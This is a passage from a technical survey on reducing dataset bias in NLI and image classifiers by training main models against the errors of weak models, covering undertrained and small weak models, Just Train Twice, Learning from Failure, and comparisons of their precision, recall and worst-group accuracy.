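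Other recent work on reward models does without a small expert. *SteerRM* (2026) debiases them through sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It objects that debiasing during training, including Shen and colleagues' method, often adds computation or changes to the architecture. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* raises a similar objection to the overhead of a separate bias model, though this overhead is modest for an expert of 560 million parameters beside a model of 7 billion. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) try to recover the non-spurious factors behind a response directly. They prove that this is possible under their assumptions about how the data arise, even without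 a stand-in for the bias.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) is closer to learning from a weak model's mistakes. It trains a model to describe the superficial features that a reward model relies on. It then rewrites the rejected response in a pair to contain such a feature, leaves the preferred response unchanged, and fine-tunes the reward model on the result. If the feature were length, for example, the rejected response would become the longer one. This creates new bias-conflicting examples, while a weak model can only find those already in the dataset.

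## Models that are weak because they are undertrained

Unlike a small network, a full-size one can learn the whole task and memorise the exceptions, so it serves as a weak model only if its learning is limited. Researchers have tried training it on few examples, stopping it after few steps, and changing its loss to prolong the early phase of training. The weak model usually has the same architecture as the main model, so researchers don't have to find a smaller one that is suitably weak.

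### Few examples

Utama and colleagues began with the observation that large pre-trained models quickly pick up surface patterns when they have little data to learn from. To test whether these patterns include dataset bias, they added a cue of known strength to MNLI. They gave the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs a number that stood for one of the labels, much as Sanh and colleagues did. Depending on the run, the number matched the correct label in 60, 70, 80 or 90% of these pairs.

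They fine-tuned BERT on the whole corpus and tested it at intervals on two versions of the test data, one in which every number indicated the correct label and one in which every number indicated a wrong label. Within 10,000 training steps, accuracy rose to 100% on the first version and fell to almost 0% on the second. The effect appeared at all four strengths and was larger the more often the number matched the label in training. At this stage BERT was predicting from the number and hardly using the sentences. Because a number that indicates the label is about as simple as a cue can be, the experiment does not show that BERT learns word overlap equally early.

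A checkpoint from early in training may be too unconfident to use as the weak model. This was true of a checkpoint trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples, but not of a model trained for three epochs on 2,000. The two models processed similar numbers of examples in total, 5,000 and 6,000, so the gain in confidence must come mainly from repetition. When an example is repeated, a model can reduce its loss by relying more heavily on a pattern it has already found, or by memorising the example.

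A model trained on so little data may well memorise it. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how language models memorise private text, found that models memorise more of each example when they train on fewer examples. Memorisation does little harm here, because Utama and colleagues use the weak model to predict the labels of the roughly 390,000 MNLI training pairs, out of 392,000, that it has not seen. If it gets one of these right, it has either guessed or learned something general.

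The main model then trains against these predictions with reweighting, PoE or confidence regularisation. The table gives averages over five runs. Its results for hand-built bias models come from the papers that proposed those models.

| Loss | MNLI | HANS | HANS, hand-built bias model | FEVER | FEVER symmetric | FEVER symmetric, hand-built bias model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5% | 61.5% | – | 85.6% | 63.1% | – |
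| Reweighting | 81.4% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| PoE | 80.7% | 68.5% | 67.9% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 66.2% |
| Confidence regularisation | 83.9% | 67.7% | 69.1% | 87.9% | 66.1% | 66.2% |

On HANS, debiasing with a weak model trained on 2,000 random examples worked about as well as debiasing with a model hand-built to capture word overlap. However, the PoE model lost 3.8 points on MNLI and ended 2.2 points below the one trained against the hand-built bias model. Utama and colleagues suggest that the undertrained model detects several biases at once, so more examples lose their influence on training. MNLI accuracy would also drop if the weak model had learned part of the task. Annealing recovered 1.2 of the lost points on MNLI but reduced accuracy on HANS to 66.8%. On FEVER, the gains were only two to three points, but in-distribution accuracy barely fell.

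QQP shows the largest gain and the largest loss. On the PAWS pairs that are not duplicates, reweighting raised the F1 score from 17.6 to 69.9, while a hand-built overlap model gave 51.2. But the F1 score for duplicates fell from 87.9 to 75.7 in QQP and from 48.7 to 43.7 in PAWS. The main model had probably started to predict "not a duplicate" too often, which accounts for some of the improvement. Confidence regularisation avoided this but gained much less, reaching 33.1 on the non-duplicates.

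The MNLI models trained with confidence regularisation were also tested on four other inference datasets to look for side effects. The model debiased with the hand-built overlap features improved on two of them, by 1.2 and 1.4 points, and got slightly worse on the other two. The model debiased with the undertrained model improved on all four, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, but they fit the idea that a weak model that sees the full input picks up more than one shortcut.

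A weak model trained on a random sample might depend heavily on which sample it gets. Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models on MNLI, varying the sample and the classifier's starting weights. Accuracy on the development set stayed between 61% and 65%. They then split the development set twice, once by whether a simple word-overlap model classified each pair correctly and once by whether a hypothesis-only model did.

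| Simple model used for the split | Weak models' accuracy on the pairs it got right | On the pairs it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Hypothesis only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The gaps are wide and consistent, so the weak models reliably used both shortcuts. A model that used only word overlap would get every pair in the top right-hand cell wrong, but the weak models got more than half of them right, so they had also learned either other shortcuts or some of the task.

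One run failed to converge and stayed at 33% accuracy, no better than guessing. Utama and colleagues think its sample may have contained too few biased examples. A random sample of 2,000 should rarely differ that much from the whole corpus, so an ordinary optimisation failure seems at least as likely. Either way, the failure is easy to spot, so one can discard the model and draw another sample.

### Few steps

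Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, keep all the training data and shorten the training. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on the full training set with the ordinary loss for *T* epochs.
2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training example that the network misclassifies.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on a dataset that contains each example in *E* *λ* times and every other example once.

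The main model's loss is therefore

*λ · Σ_E ℓ(x, y) + Σ_rest ℓ(x, y)*

where *ℓ* is the ordinary loss for one example. The method uses only whether the weak model was right, so it doesn't matter how confident the weak model was. It also leaves the bias-aligned examples at their normal weight, whereas reweighting by probability can reduce their weight almost to zero.

They compared it with ordinary training and with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group and needs a group label for every training example. The four datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, MNLI and CivilComments. The biased feature in MNLI is negation. CivilComments consists of online comments to classify as toxic or not, and its biased feature is a mention of a demographic group.

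| Dataset | Epochs *T*, copies *λ* | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Just Train Twice | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60, 100 | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| CelebA | 1, 50 | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 95.6% | 88.0% |
| MNLI | 2, 6 | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 82.4% | 78.6% |
| CivilComments | 2, 6 | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 91.1% |

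Sixty epochs is a short training run on Waterbirds because the dataset has only 4,795 training images. The weak model processes about 290,000 images in all, compared with 163,000 in its single epoch on CelebA. Its very low learning rate and very strong weight decay also slow the fitting of exceptions.

On average, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. The figure was 48% on MNLI and 95% on CivilComments, but the CivilComments result has little to do with the bias. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well on that dataset as group DRO. The weak model's errors there were mostly failures to recognise the rarer label. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common among its errors as in the training data, whichever group they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were less than a tenth as common.

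The same thing happened to a lesser degree on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues report how over- or under-represented each group was among the errors, and multiplying these ratios by the group sizes gives the make-up of the error set.

| Group | Share of training images | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (bias-conflicting) | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water (bias-conflicting) | 4% | 27% |
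| Waterbirds on water (bias-aligned) | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land (bias-aligned) | 73% | 1% |

The weak model's errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ordinary training does worst. More than half of its errors were bias-aligned, probably because waterbirds make up only 23% of the images. The bias-aligned errors still helped. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead used the true group labels to upsample exactly the bias-conflicting examples, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below the results with the weak model's errors. Some of the method's success on these datasets therefore comes from correcting label imbalance.

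The specific images in the error set seem to matter little. Replacing each one with a random image from the same group left worst-group accuracy at 86.0%.

The signal was weakest on MNLI, where the worst group was neutral pairs with negation. The error set contained 67% of these pairs, but they made up only 2.2% of the error set. By the same calculation, the weak model misclassified about 30% of the training set. Upsampling so many ordinary examples helps to explain why the main model gained 4.7 points on the worst group but lost 3.8 points on average.

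Liu and colleagues also tried updating the error set during the main model's training, using that model's current errors. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% when they updated the set every 50 epochs, 86.8% every 30, 72.1% every 20 and 77.1% every 10. They do not have an explanation, but the main model may soon get many of the upsampled examples right, so that they drop out of the set before the model has learned them securely. The related method CVaR DRO, which always trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, has a similar weakness. On Waterbirds, the share of the worst group in that fraction fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and worst-group accuracy reached only 75.9%.

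The method needs no group labels for the training data. However, Liu and colleagues chose *T*, *λ* and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, so someone still has to know what the bias is.

### A loss that prolongs early learning

Nam and colleagues, whose experiments with swapped tasks had shown that a harmful bias is learned first, never stop the weak model. They train it alongside the main model and change its loss so that it goes on learning mainly from the examples it already predicts well. If *p* is the probability that the weak model gives to the right label, the generalised cross-entropy loss is

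*L(p) = (1 − p^q) / q*

where *q* is greater than 0 and at most 1. As *q* approaches 0, the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy, *−log p*. At *q* = 1 it is simply *1 − p*.

The derivative of *L* with respect to *p* is *−p^(q−1)*, and the derivative of *−log p* is *−1/p*. Dividing one by the other leaves *p^q*. By the chain rule, the same factor applies to the gradient for every parameter *θ* of the network:

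*∂L/∂θ = p^q · ∂(−log p)/∂θ*

Since *p* is below 1, the factor never enlarges a gradient. It leaves the gradient almost unchanged when *p* is high and shrinks it when *p* is low, so well-predicted examples gain influence only relative to the others.

The gradient with respect to the right label's logit has size *1 − p* under ordinary cross-entropy and *p^q · (1 − p)* under the generalised loss. The table uses *q* = 0.7, a common choice. *EMO-Debias* (2025), a benchmark of methods for reducing gender bias in speech emotion recognition, still uses it.

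| Probability of the right label | Gradient, ordinary | Gradient, generalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient grows as the prediction gets worse, but under the generalised loss it is largest at *p = q/(1 + q)*, about 0.41 here, and shrinks below that. So an example that the weak model gets badly wrong has almost no effect on that model's training.

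Suppose 95 of 100 examples are bias-aligned and five are bias-conflicting, and the weak model gives the right label a probability of 0.98 on the aligned examples and 0.02 on the conflicting ones. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradients add up to 1.9 for the aligned examples and 4.9 for the conflicting ones, so training now concentrates on the conflicting examples. With the generalised loss, the sums are 1.9 and 0.3, so the aligned examples still dominate. This makes the early phase last longer, but it still ends eventually because the gradient on the conflicting examples never reaches zero.

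Nam and colleagues took this loss from work on mislabelled data, where badly predicted examples often have wrong labels and a model does better not to fit them. In debiasing, not fitting badly predicted examples keeps the weak model mispredicting the examples that matter most.

The main model trains with ordinary cross-entropy, multiplied by a weight they call relative difficulty. If *C_W* is the weak model's cross-entropy on an example and *C_M* the main model's, the weight is

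*C_W / (C_W + C_M)*

At the start of training, the two models' losses are similar, so every weight is close to 0.5. Suppose the main model later gives the right label a probability of 60%. The weight is then 0.04 if the weak model gives that label 98%, and 0.88 if it gives it 2%. For each batch, the weak model takes one step on its own loss, which doesn't depend on the main model, and the main model takes one step on the weighted loss.

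The next table shows accuracy on test data where the label and the biased feature are uncorrelated. Group DRO again uses the group labels.

| Task | Bias-aligned share in training | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 95% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| Coloured MNIST | 99.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
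| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| CelebA, hair colour | – | 70.3% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | – | 62.0% | 66.2% | 64.9% |

The method beat group DRO in five of the six rows without using group labels. This is less surprising given that group DRO optimises for the worst group rather than the average over groups. Group DRO did better on the faces that conflict with the bias, for both hair colour (83.4% against 81.2%) and make-up (50.2% against 45.5%).

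Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions, showing each action in its typical place for training and elsewhere for testing. For example, climbers appear on rock walls in the training photographs. Average accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

The method depends on the change of loss. Training the weak model with ordinary cross-entropy, with everything else unchanged, gave 49.9% accuracy on Coloured MNIST with 99% bias-aligned examples, no better than the 50.3% of ordinary training and far below the 74.0% of the full method. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 it gave 25.2%, compared with 22.7% for ordinary training and 41.4% for the full method. The loss matters because, as the training curves show, the ordinary network got about half of the bias-conflicting digits right, while the weak model trained with the generalised loss stayed close to guessing.

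The loss matters less for text. Liu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, and validation selected a *q* of 0.5 for both image datasets, 0.1 for MNLI and 0.00001 for CivilComments. The last value makes the loss almost the same as ordinary cross-entropy. The method's worst-group accuracy was 78.0% on Waterbirds, 77.2% on CelebA, 70.2% on MNLI and 58.8% on CivilComments, which was higher than ordinary training on all four datasets but lower than *Just Train Twice*.

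### The stopping problem

A weak model's errors are useful for debiasing only after it has learned the bias and before it has memorised the exceptions. Liu and colleagues trained weak models on Waterbirds for different lengths of time, from 20 to 100 epochs. The main model's worst-group accuracy was high when the weak model had trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and lower when it had trained for less or more time.

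When a bias is easy enough to learn, a weak model can become useful for debiasing early in training. In *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026), a weak model trained for one epoch on a version of MNIST with coloured backgrounds predicted labels that closely matched the colours. Debiasing with these predictions raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.4% when 99.7% of the training examples were bias-aligned.

On more realistic images, a weak model's errors may not cleanly pick out the bias-conflicting examples at any point in training. Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, trained weak models for 30 epochs with ordinary and with generalised cross-entropy and recorded each group's training error after every epoch. The models learned either to detect smiling in CelebA photographs, where gender and age were the biased features, or to tell city cars from country cars in UrbanCars, where the background and a second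 object were. In both tasks, and with both losses, errors on the bias-conflicting examples fell as training went on. On CelebA the ordinary network ended with almost none. The generalised loss delayed memorisation of these examples but did not prevent it.

In the earliest epochs, the models still misclassified a noticeable share of the bias-aligned examples, which far outnumbered the conflicting ones. Each training set had 8,000 images, and each biased feature matched the label in 95% of them. If the two features vary independently, about 7,200 images are aligned with both and 800 conflict with at least one. A weak model that misclassifies only 10% of the aligned images therefore makes about 720 errors on them, nearly as many as there are conflicting images.

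Validation loss, the usual criterion for deciding when to stop training, does not help here. A validation set drawn like the training data is mostly bias-aligned, so its loss can keep improving while the model memorises the exceptions. *TRAP* describes this in language models trained on learnable text mixed with a small share of text that they can only memorise. A model trained on the minority alone reached its lowest validation loss after one epoch. In the mixture, the majority kept the validation loss falling for several more epochs, each of which was another pass over the minority. This lasted longer when the minority was rarer. The minority consisted of secrets with no pattern to learn, so it is only partly comparable to bias-conflicting examples, but the stopping rule fails for the same reason.

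Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino (2024), in *Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation*, measured how well errors identify bias-conflicting examples during training. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, they correlated whether an ordinary network got an example right with whether the example was bias-aligned. The correlation was clearly positive once the network had begun to fit the data, and about 0.6 when training accuracy reached 75%. The 0.6 is best taken as approximate, because if a quarter of the examples are errors and 5% conflict with the bias (the proportion in most of their analyses), the correlation cannot exceed 0.4 even if every conflicting example is among the errors.

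They then compared two ways of dividing the training set. The first stops training at a chosen training accuracy and separates out the examples the network gets wrong at that point. The second uses the whole history of predictions. Every five epochs, it lowers the training weight of examples the network often got wrong. The reduction is 0.8 for an example that was wrong all five times and zero for one that was wrong only once. At the end, examples the network never classified correctly count as bias-conflicting. The main model trains on blends of images from the two groups.

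| Division of the training set | F1, 95% aligned | Test accuracy, 95% aligned | F1, 99.5% aligned | Test accuracy, 99.5% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 1.00 | 66.3% | 1.00 | 49.0% |
| Prediction history | 0.74 | 64.6% | 0.59 | 43.7% |
| Errors at one stopping point | 0.65 | 60.9% | 0.54 | 42.5% |
| Random | 0.37 | 50.3% | 0.32 | 21.5% |

The history gave a better division than a single stopping point at every level of bias. The F1 scores appear to be averages over the two groups, judging by the scores for a random division. The score for the large aligned group is easily above 0.9, so an average of 0.54 means the division identified the conflicting examples very imprecisely. The main model still reached 42.5%, much closer to the result with the true groups than with random ones. A rough division can be enough, at least for this way of training the main model. At the 95% level,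 this training improved on ordinary training's 45.2% even with random groups.

Hu and colleagues also halve the weak model's weight for each misclassified example after every epoch, unless the error rate on that class is still high enough to suggest that the model hasn't learned the class yet. The main model's weight for each example is the inverse of the weak model's, adjusted so that every class has the same total weight. After five halvings, an example has a weight of 1/32 in the weak model's training and, before the adjustment, 32 in the main model's. Lowering an example's weight makes the weak model more likely to get it wrong again, and the model's training error on the conflicting groups stayed high throughout.

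On new images, the model differed little from other weak models. Its accuracy on bias-conflicting test images was 65.5% on CelebA and 45.3% on UrbanCars, compared with 68.5% and 49.6% for an ordinary network. A network trained with generalised cross-entropy was within half a percentage point of the ordinary one on both datasets. All these models had learned similar general patterns and differed mainly in how many of the exceptions in the training set they had memorised.

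The worst-group accuracies below are for the main model. BFFHQ is a dataset of faces in which age is the label and gender is the biased feature. In the version used here, 0.5% of the examples conflict with the bias.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 36.0% | 35.5% | 38.7% | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| UrbanCars | 19.2% | 35.7% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 48.5% |
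| BFFHQ | 35.6% | 33.2% | 40.8% | – | 48.8% |

Echoes has a clear lead, but the comparison favours it. Group DRO barely improved on ordinary training, even though it had the true group labels. It worked well for Liu and colleagues, who tuned it for worst-group accuracy. Hu and colleagues assumed that nobody knew the bias, so they trained every method for 100 epochs and reported the results from the last epoch. Their figures show how the methods perform when nobody can choose a good time to stop training, and are little guide to the best each can do. The gain on CelebA also came with a drop in average accuracy over the groups, from 76.0% to 69.5%.

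The advantage of training a weak model on a small part of the data is that it cannot memorise the rest. To test how much data a network needs to learn the bias, Hu and colleagues trained networks on fractions of each dataset for 100 epochs and measured their accuracy on bias-aligned test images.

| Share of training data | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.4% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 86.0% |
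| 20% | 94.4% | 85.2% |
| 10% | 94.0% | 80.0% |

With a tenth of the data, or 800 images, accuracy on bias-aligned images fell by 4 points on CelebA and 12 on UrbanCars. They conclude that part of the data is enough to learn the bias. The evidence is incomplete, because a model that had learned the task would also do well on these images, and they do not report accuracy on bias-conflicting ones. But the result agrees with Utama and colleagues' finding that half a percent of the data was enough on MNLI.

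*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) takes the separation further and trains the weak model on artificially generated images that reproduce the bias. The weak model then classifies the real training images, which it was not trained on. An image counts as bias-conflicting if the weak model misclassifies it. A stricter variant excludes milder errors by also requiring the image's loss to be well above average. Longer training can no longer make the weak model memorise the real exceptions, though the model could still learn more of the task.

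## How undertrained and small models compare

In papers published the same year, Sanh et al. and Utama et al. both trained BERT-base on MNLI with PoE and tested it on HANS. They differed mainly in how they made the weak model weak, so their results are a good place to start comparing undertrained and small models.

### Scores on MNLI and HANS

Sanh and colleagues list both sets of results side by side. The overall HANS figures below are the averages of the two halves.

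| Weak model | Loss | MNLI | HANS, entailed | HANS, non-entailed | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (two layers) | PoE | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
| Undertrained (2,000 examples) | PoE | 80.7% | 86.1% | 55.2% | 70.7% |
| Small (two layers) | PoE with added cross-entropy | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |
| Undertrained (2,000 examples) | PoE with annealing | 81.9% | 88.4% | 47.1% | 67.8% |

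With plain PoE, the main models trained using the two weak models differ by 0.7 points on MNLI and 1.2 points on the non-entailed half of HANS. The HANS difference is well within the variation between runs. With the small weak model, accuracy on the non-entailed half had a standard deviation of 5.9 points over six runs. The comparison gives no spread for the undertrained one, but if it was similar over five runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so two equally good methods could end up seven points apart. MNLI accuracy is much more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so that difference may be real, but it could also come from other differences between the two sets of experiments.

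The undertrained model's HANS scores are also uncertain because the two halves average 70.7%, but Utama and colleagues report 68.5% in their main results. For the annealed version, the figures are 67.8% and 66.8%. The small weak model is either two points worse overall than the undertrained model or slightly better, depending on which figure one uses.

The bottom two rows compare the softened losses. Overall HANS accuracy is again almost the same, and the small weak model lowers MNLI accuracy by 1.4 points less. However, the user chooses the strength of the softening in both methods, and a different choice would change both scores.

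The results are so close that the two methods probably don't differ much on this task, but they don't show that the small and undertrained models make the same mistakes. The small model gets 66.9% of MNLI's development set right and the undertrained ones get 61% to 65%, so each misclassifies about a third of the pairs. In principle, these could be entirely different pairs. Results on HANS can't rule this out, because HANS tests only for reliance on word overlap, which both kinds of model use.

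The correlation between an undertrained model's loss and a small model's loss on each example would show how far their mistakes agree. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models find the same examples hard. Sanh and colleagues calculated the same correlation for their weak and main models, and found that it was lower after PoE training than after training with added cross-entropy. A fuller test would train weak models of both kinds to equal accuracy and keep the main model, the loss and all other settings the same. Neither group did this, although their weak models' accuracies happen to be only a few points apart.

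### Precision and recall of the errors

When researchers know which training examples conflict with the bias, they can treat the weak model's errors as the output of a detector and score it in the usual way:

*precision = conflicting examples among the errors / all errors*

*recall = conflicting examples among the errors / all conflicting examples*

If precision is low, the main model's extra training goes to ordinary examples, and if recall is low, that training leaves out many of the examples that could correct the model.

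In an invented example, a training set has 9,500 bias-aligned and 500 bias-conflicting examples. A small, weak model gets 10% of the aligned examples and 90% of the conflicting ones wrong. A larger model gets 1% of the aligned examples and 50% of the conflicting ones wrong.

| Weak model | Aligned errors | Conflicting errors | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 950 | 450 | 32% | 90% |
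| Larger | 95 | 250 | 72% | 50% |

The small model follows the shortcut almost everywhere, so its mistakes include most of the conflicting examples, but they also include aligned examples that are difficult. Because there are 19 times as many aligned examples as conflicting ones, even a modest error rate on the aligned examples greatly lowers precision. The larger model has learned the aligned examples well, but it has also memorised half of the conflicting ones, so its mistakes don't include them. An undertrained model can resemble either one, depending on when training stops.

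Which model is more useful depends on how the main model uses the errors. Suppose it trains on several copies of each error and one copy of everything else, as in *Just Train Twice*. With six copies, conflicting examples make up 16% of the enlarged dataset if the errors come from the small model and 15% if they come from the larger one. With 50 copies, the shares are 29% and 47%, so heavy upweighting favours the larger model, whose errors have higher precision. But those errors include only 250 distinct conflicting examples, compared with the small model's 450, and a main model can memorise the smaller set more easily.

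### A shallow network as a detector

Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, measured this trade-off. Their own weak model is neither small nor undertrained. It is a full-size network with an extra loss that encourages its internal features to duplicate one another. If *Cᵢⱼ* is the correlation between features *i* and *j* over a batch, the extra loss is

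*−Σ Cᵢⱼ²*, summed over all pairs with *i ≠ j*

The more redundant the features, the fewer distinct patterns the network can represent, which limits it much as a shortage of parameters would.

In an appendix, they tested a plain network with three convolutional layers as the weak model and compared it with a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 appears to have been trained with the extra loss too, since its scores on Corrupted CIFAR-10 match those the paper gives elsewhere for the regularised network. The right-hand column can be calculated from the precision, recall and size of each group.

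| Dataset | Weak model | Precision | Recall | Share of aligned images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Shallow | 64.7% | 59.5% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 71.4% | 51.4% | 1.1% |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | Shallow | 27.5% | 33.8% | 22% |
| CelebA, heavy make-up | ResNet-18 | 55.3% | 32.5% | 6.5% |

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shallow network has higher recall and lower precision, as in the invented case, but the differences are much smaller. Both are far better than an ordinary ResNet-18 trained without the extra loss, which misclassified almost none of the conflicting images (0.06% recall).

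On CelebA, the shallow network loses half the precision and gains almost no recall. Its precision is only slightly better than that of a random selection of images, which would be about 20% because that is the share of training images that conflict with the bias. Most of these images show women without heavy make-up.

Park and colleagues conclude that the trade-off gets worse on a larger dataset, but the training method also differed between the two datasets. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, both networks learned from the labels. On CelebA, they first trained without labels, by learning to recognise two altered copies of the same photograph as a pair, and then only the last layer learned from the labels. Park and colleagues note that this kind of pre-training benefits more from large networks than ordinary training does. The shallow network may therefore have failed because it learned all features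 poorly, including those of the bias.

Undertraining did not help in this setting either. Park and colleagues stopped the label-free training after 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 epochs on a set of face photographs where age was the biased feature. Accuracy on bias-conflicting faces stayed between 31.6% and 33.0%, so stopping earlier did not make the model more biased. The usual argument for undertraining concerns the order in which a network learns to predict labels, so it may not apply to training without labels.

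They also measured *Just Train Twice*, whose undertrained model does learn from labels, on Waterbirds. This model had a precision of 49.0% and a recall of 48.8%, compared with 54.8% and 55.0% for the regularised network and 37.8% and 11.7% for an ordinary one. The precision is close to Liu and colleagues' own finding that 46% of the errors were bias-conflicting. The comparison included no shallow network, so it doesn't show how small models compare with undertrained ones.

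Another experiment used images of digits with two biases. The background colour on the left matched the label 99% of the time, and the one on the right matched it 95% of the time. The table gives accuracy on test images where only one of the two colours matches the label. Two of the rows use Nam and colleagues' method, *Learning from Failure*.

| Model | Only the left colour matches | Only the right colour matches |
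|---|---|---|
| Weak model, *Learning from Failure* | 98.8% | 3.2% |
| Weak model, redundant features | 41.6% | 8.7% |
| Main model, *Learning from Failure* | 4.7% | 98.6% |
| Main model, trained on the errors of the redundant-feature model | 97.0% | 79.1% |

The weak model in *Learning from Failure* followed the left colour and ignored the right one. The main model then learned to avoid the left colour and relied on the right one. The weak model with redundant features used both colours, and the main model trained using its errors depended much less on either. A loss that reinforces whatever the weak model predicts well can make it settle on the strongest shortcut. This evidence comes from one loss and one artificial dataset, though, and the undertrained models that Utama and colleagues fine-tuned on 2,000 examples picked up at least two of MNLI's shortcuts.

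### Why a frozen small model failed elsewhere

When Clark and colleagues trained a large model against a frozen small one, as Sanh and colleagues did, the method always worked poorly. It sometimes left the large model close to chance, though they give no scores. They think the small models were strong enough to learn far more than the bias, so the large model had to avoid valid ways of doing the task.

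To cover a wide range of possible biases, they deliberately chose small models that did well when trained alone and had at most half the large model's parameters. The two-layer BERT that succeeded on MNLI had about one twenty-seventh. It also differed from these small models in accuracy.

| Task | Weak model alone | Main model, ordinary training | Training against the frozen weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
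| Visual questions | 67% | 73.4% | Failed |
| Six classes of animal | about 81% | 90.7% | Failed |
| MNLI, small weak model | 66.9% | 84.5% | Worked |
| MNLI, undertrained weak model | 61–65% | 84.5% | Worked |

To compare tasks with different numbers of labels, one can divide the weak model's improvement over guessing by the main model's. The result is 87% on the animals, where guessing gives 17% accuracy. On MNLI, where guessing gives 33%, it is 66% for the small model and between 54% and 62% for the undertrained ones. The visual questions have no simple guessing rate, but the weak model is only about six points behind the main model.

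Two of these small models also relied on part of the large one. The small model for visual questions took its representations of the question and the image from inside the large model, which had already trained on images and captions. The one for animals branched off after the large network's first block of layers.

Experiments by both groups support this explanation. The main model that Sanh and colleagues trained against their largest weak model collapsed in the way that Clark and colleagues describe. In the mixed capacity ensembles, branching the small model off later in the animal network had a similar effect. Branching after the first block worked best, while the second gave weaker gains and the third gave negative results. On MNLI, Clark and colleagues got no positive results with a small model that used BERT's third or sixth layer, and they suspect that even these layers can represent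 a great deal.

The explanation is weakest for MNLI, the one dataset that both groups used. Clark and colleagues' small model combined fixed word vectors with a simple form of attention between the two sentences, and had no language-model pre-training. They do not report its accuracy when trained alone. If it was close to 67%, the model's strength cannot explain why it failed where the two-layer BERT succeeded. Memorisation is another possible cause. A network trained from scratch may fit its training examples much better than new ones, and its overconfidence on the training examples would then push the main model away from correct answers.

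### Capacity, training time and training-set size in one setup

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) varied model capacity, training time and the amount of data in the same setup, but did not use the resulting models for debiasing. A model amplifies a bias if its predictions follow the bias more closely than the true labels do.

They randomly divided the classes of a standard image dataset into a positive and a negative half, then inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative. They inverted positive images with probability *1/2 − ε* and negative ones with probability *1/2 + ε*, so a larger *ε* means a stronger bias. With *ε* = 0.3, 80% of the inverted images have a negative label. If a model labels 85% of the inverted test images negative and 85% of the others positive, the amplification is 0.05. A model that used only the inversion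 would label all inverted images negative and all others positive, which gives 0.20, the maximum at this strength.

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-100 and a 110-layer network. When the researchers varied the network's depth, its width or the strength of weight decay, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on both sides. They suggest that small networks depend on the inversion because it is easy to extract, while large ones can extract both the inversion and the image's content, and use the inversion to become more confident.

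This supports using small weak models. Amplification also rises on the right of the V, but that does not mean that large, fully trained networks would work too. Amplification is measured on test images, and these networks have memorised most of the exceptions in the training set, so they make few mistakes on them.

Training time had a simpler effect. At *ε* = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training and then declined, with a small increase each time the learning rate dropped. The network quickly became accurate on images that agreed with the bias, while its accuracy on the others started very low and rose slowly. When Hall and colleagues swapped the task and the bias, so that the network had to detect inversion, it dampened the bias early in training instead. They also blended a photograph that determined the label with one that was only correlated with it, in varying proportions.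 The network amplified the correlation when the correlated photograph was more visible and dampened it when that photograph was faint. Both results agree with Nam and colleagues' finding that a bias does harm only when it is easier to learn than the task.

The result for training-set size is less encouraging for undertraining. Amplification fell as the training set grew beyond a certain size, but it was also low when the set was very small. Hall and colleagues attribute the low amplification on very small sets to overfitting. A network that learns accidental patterns in a small sample does not capture the true correlation, so it cannot amplify that correlation.

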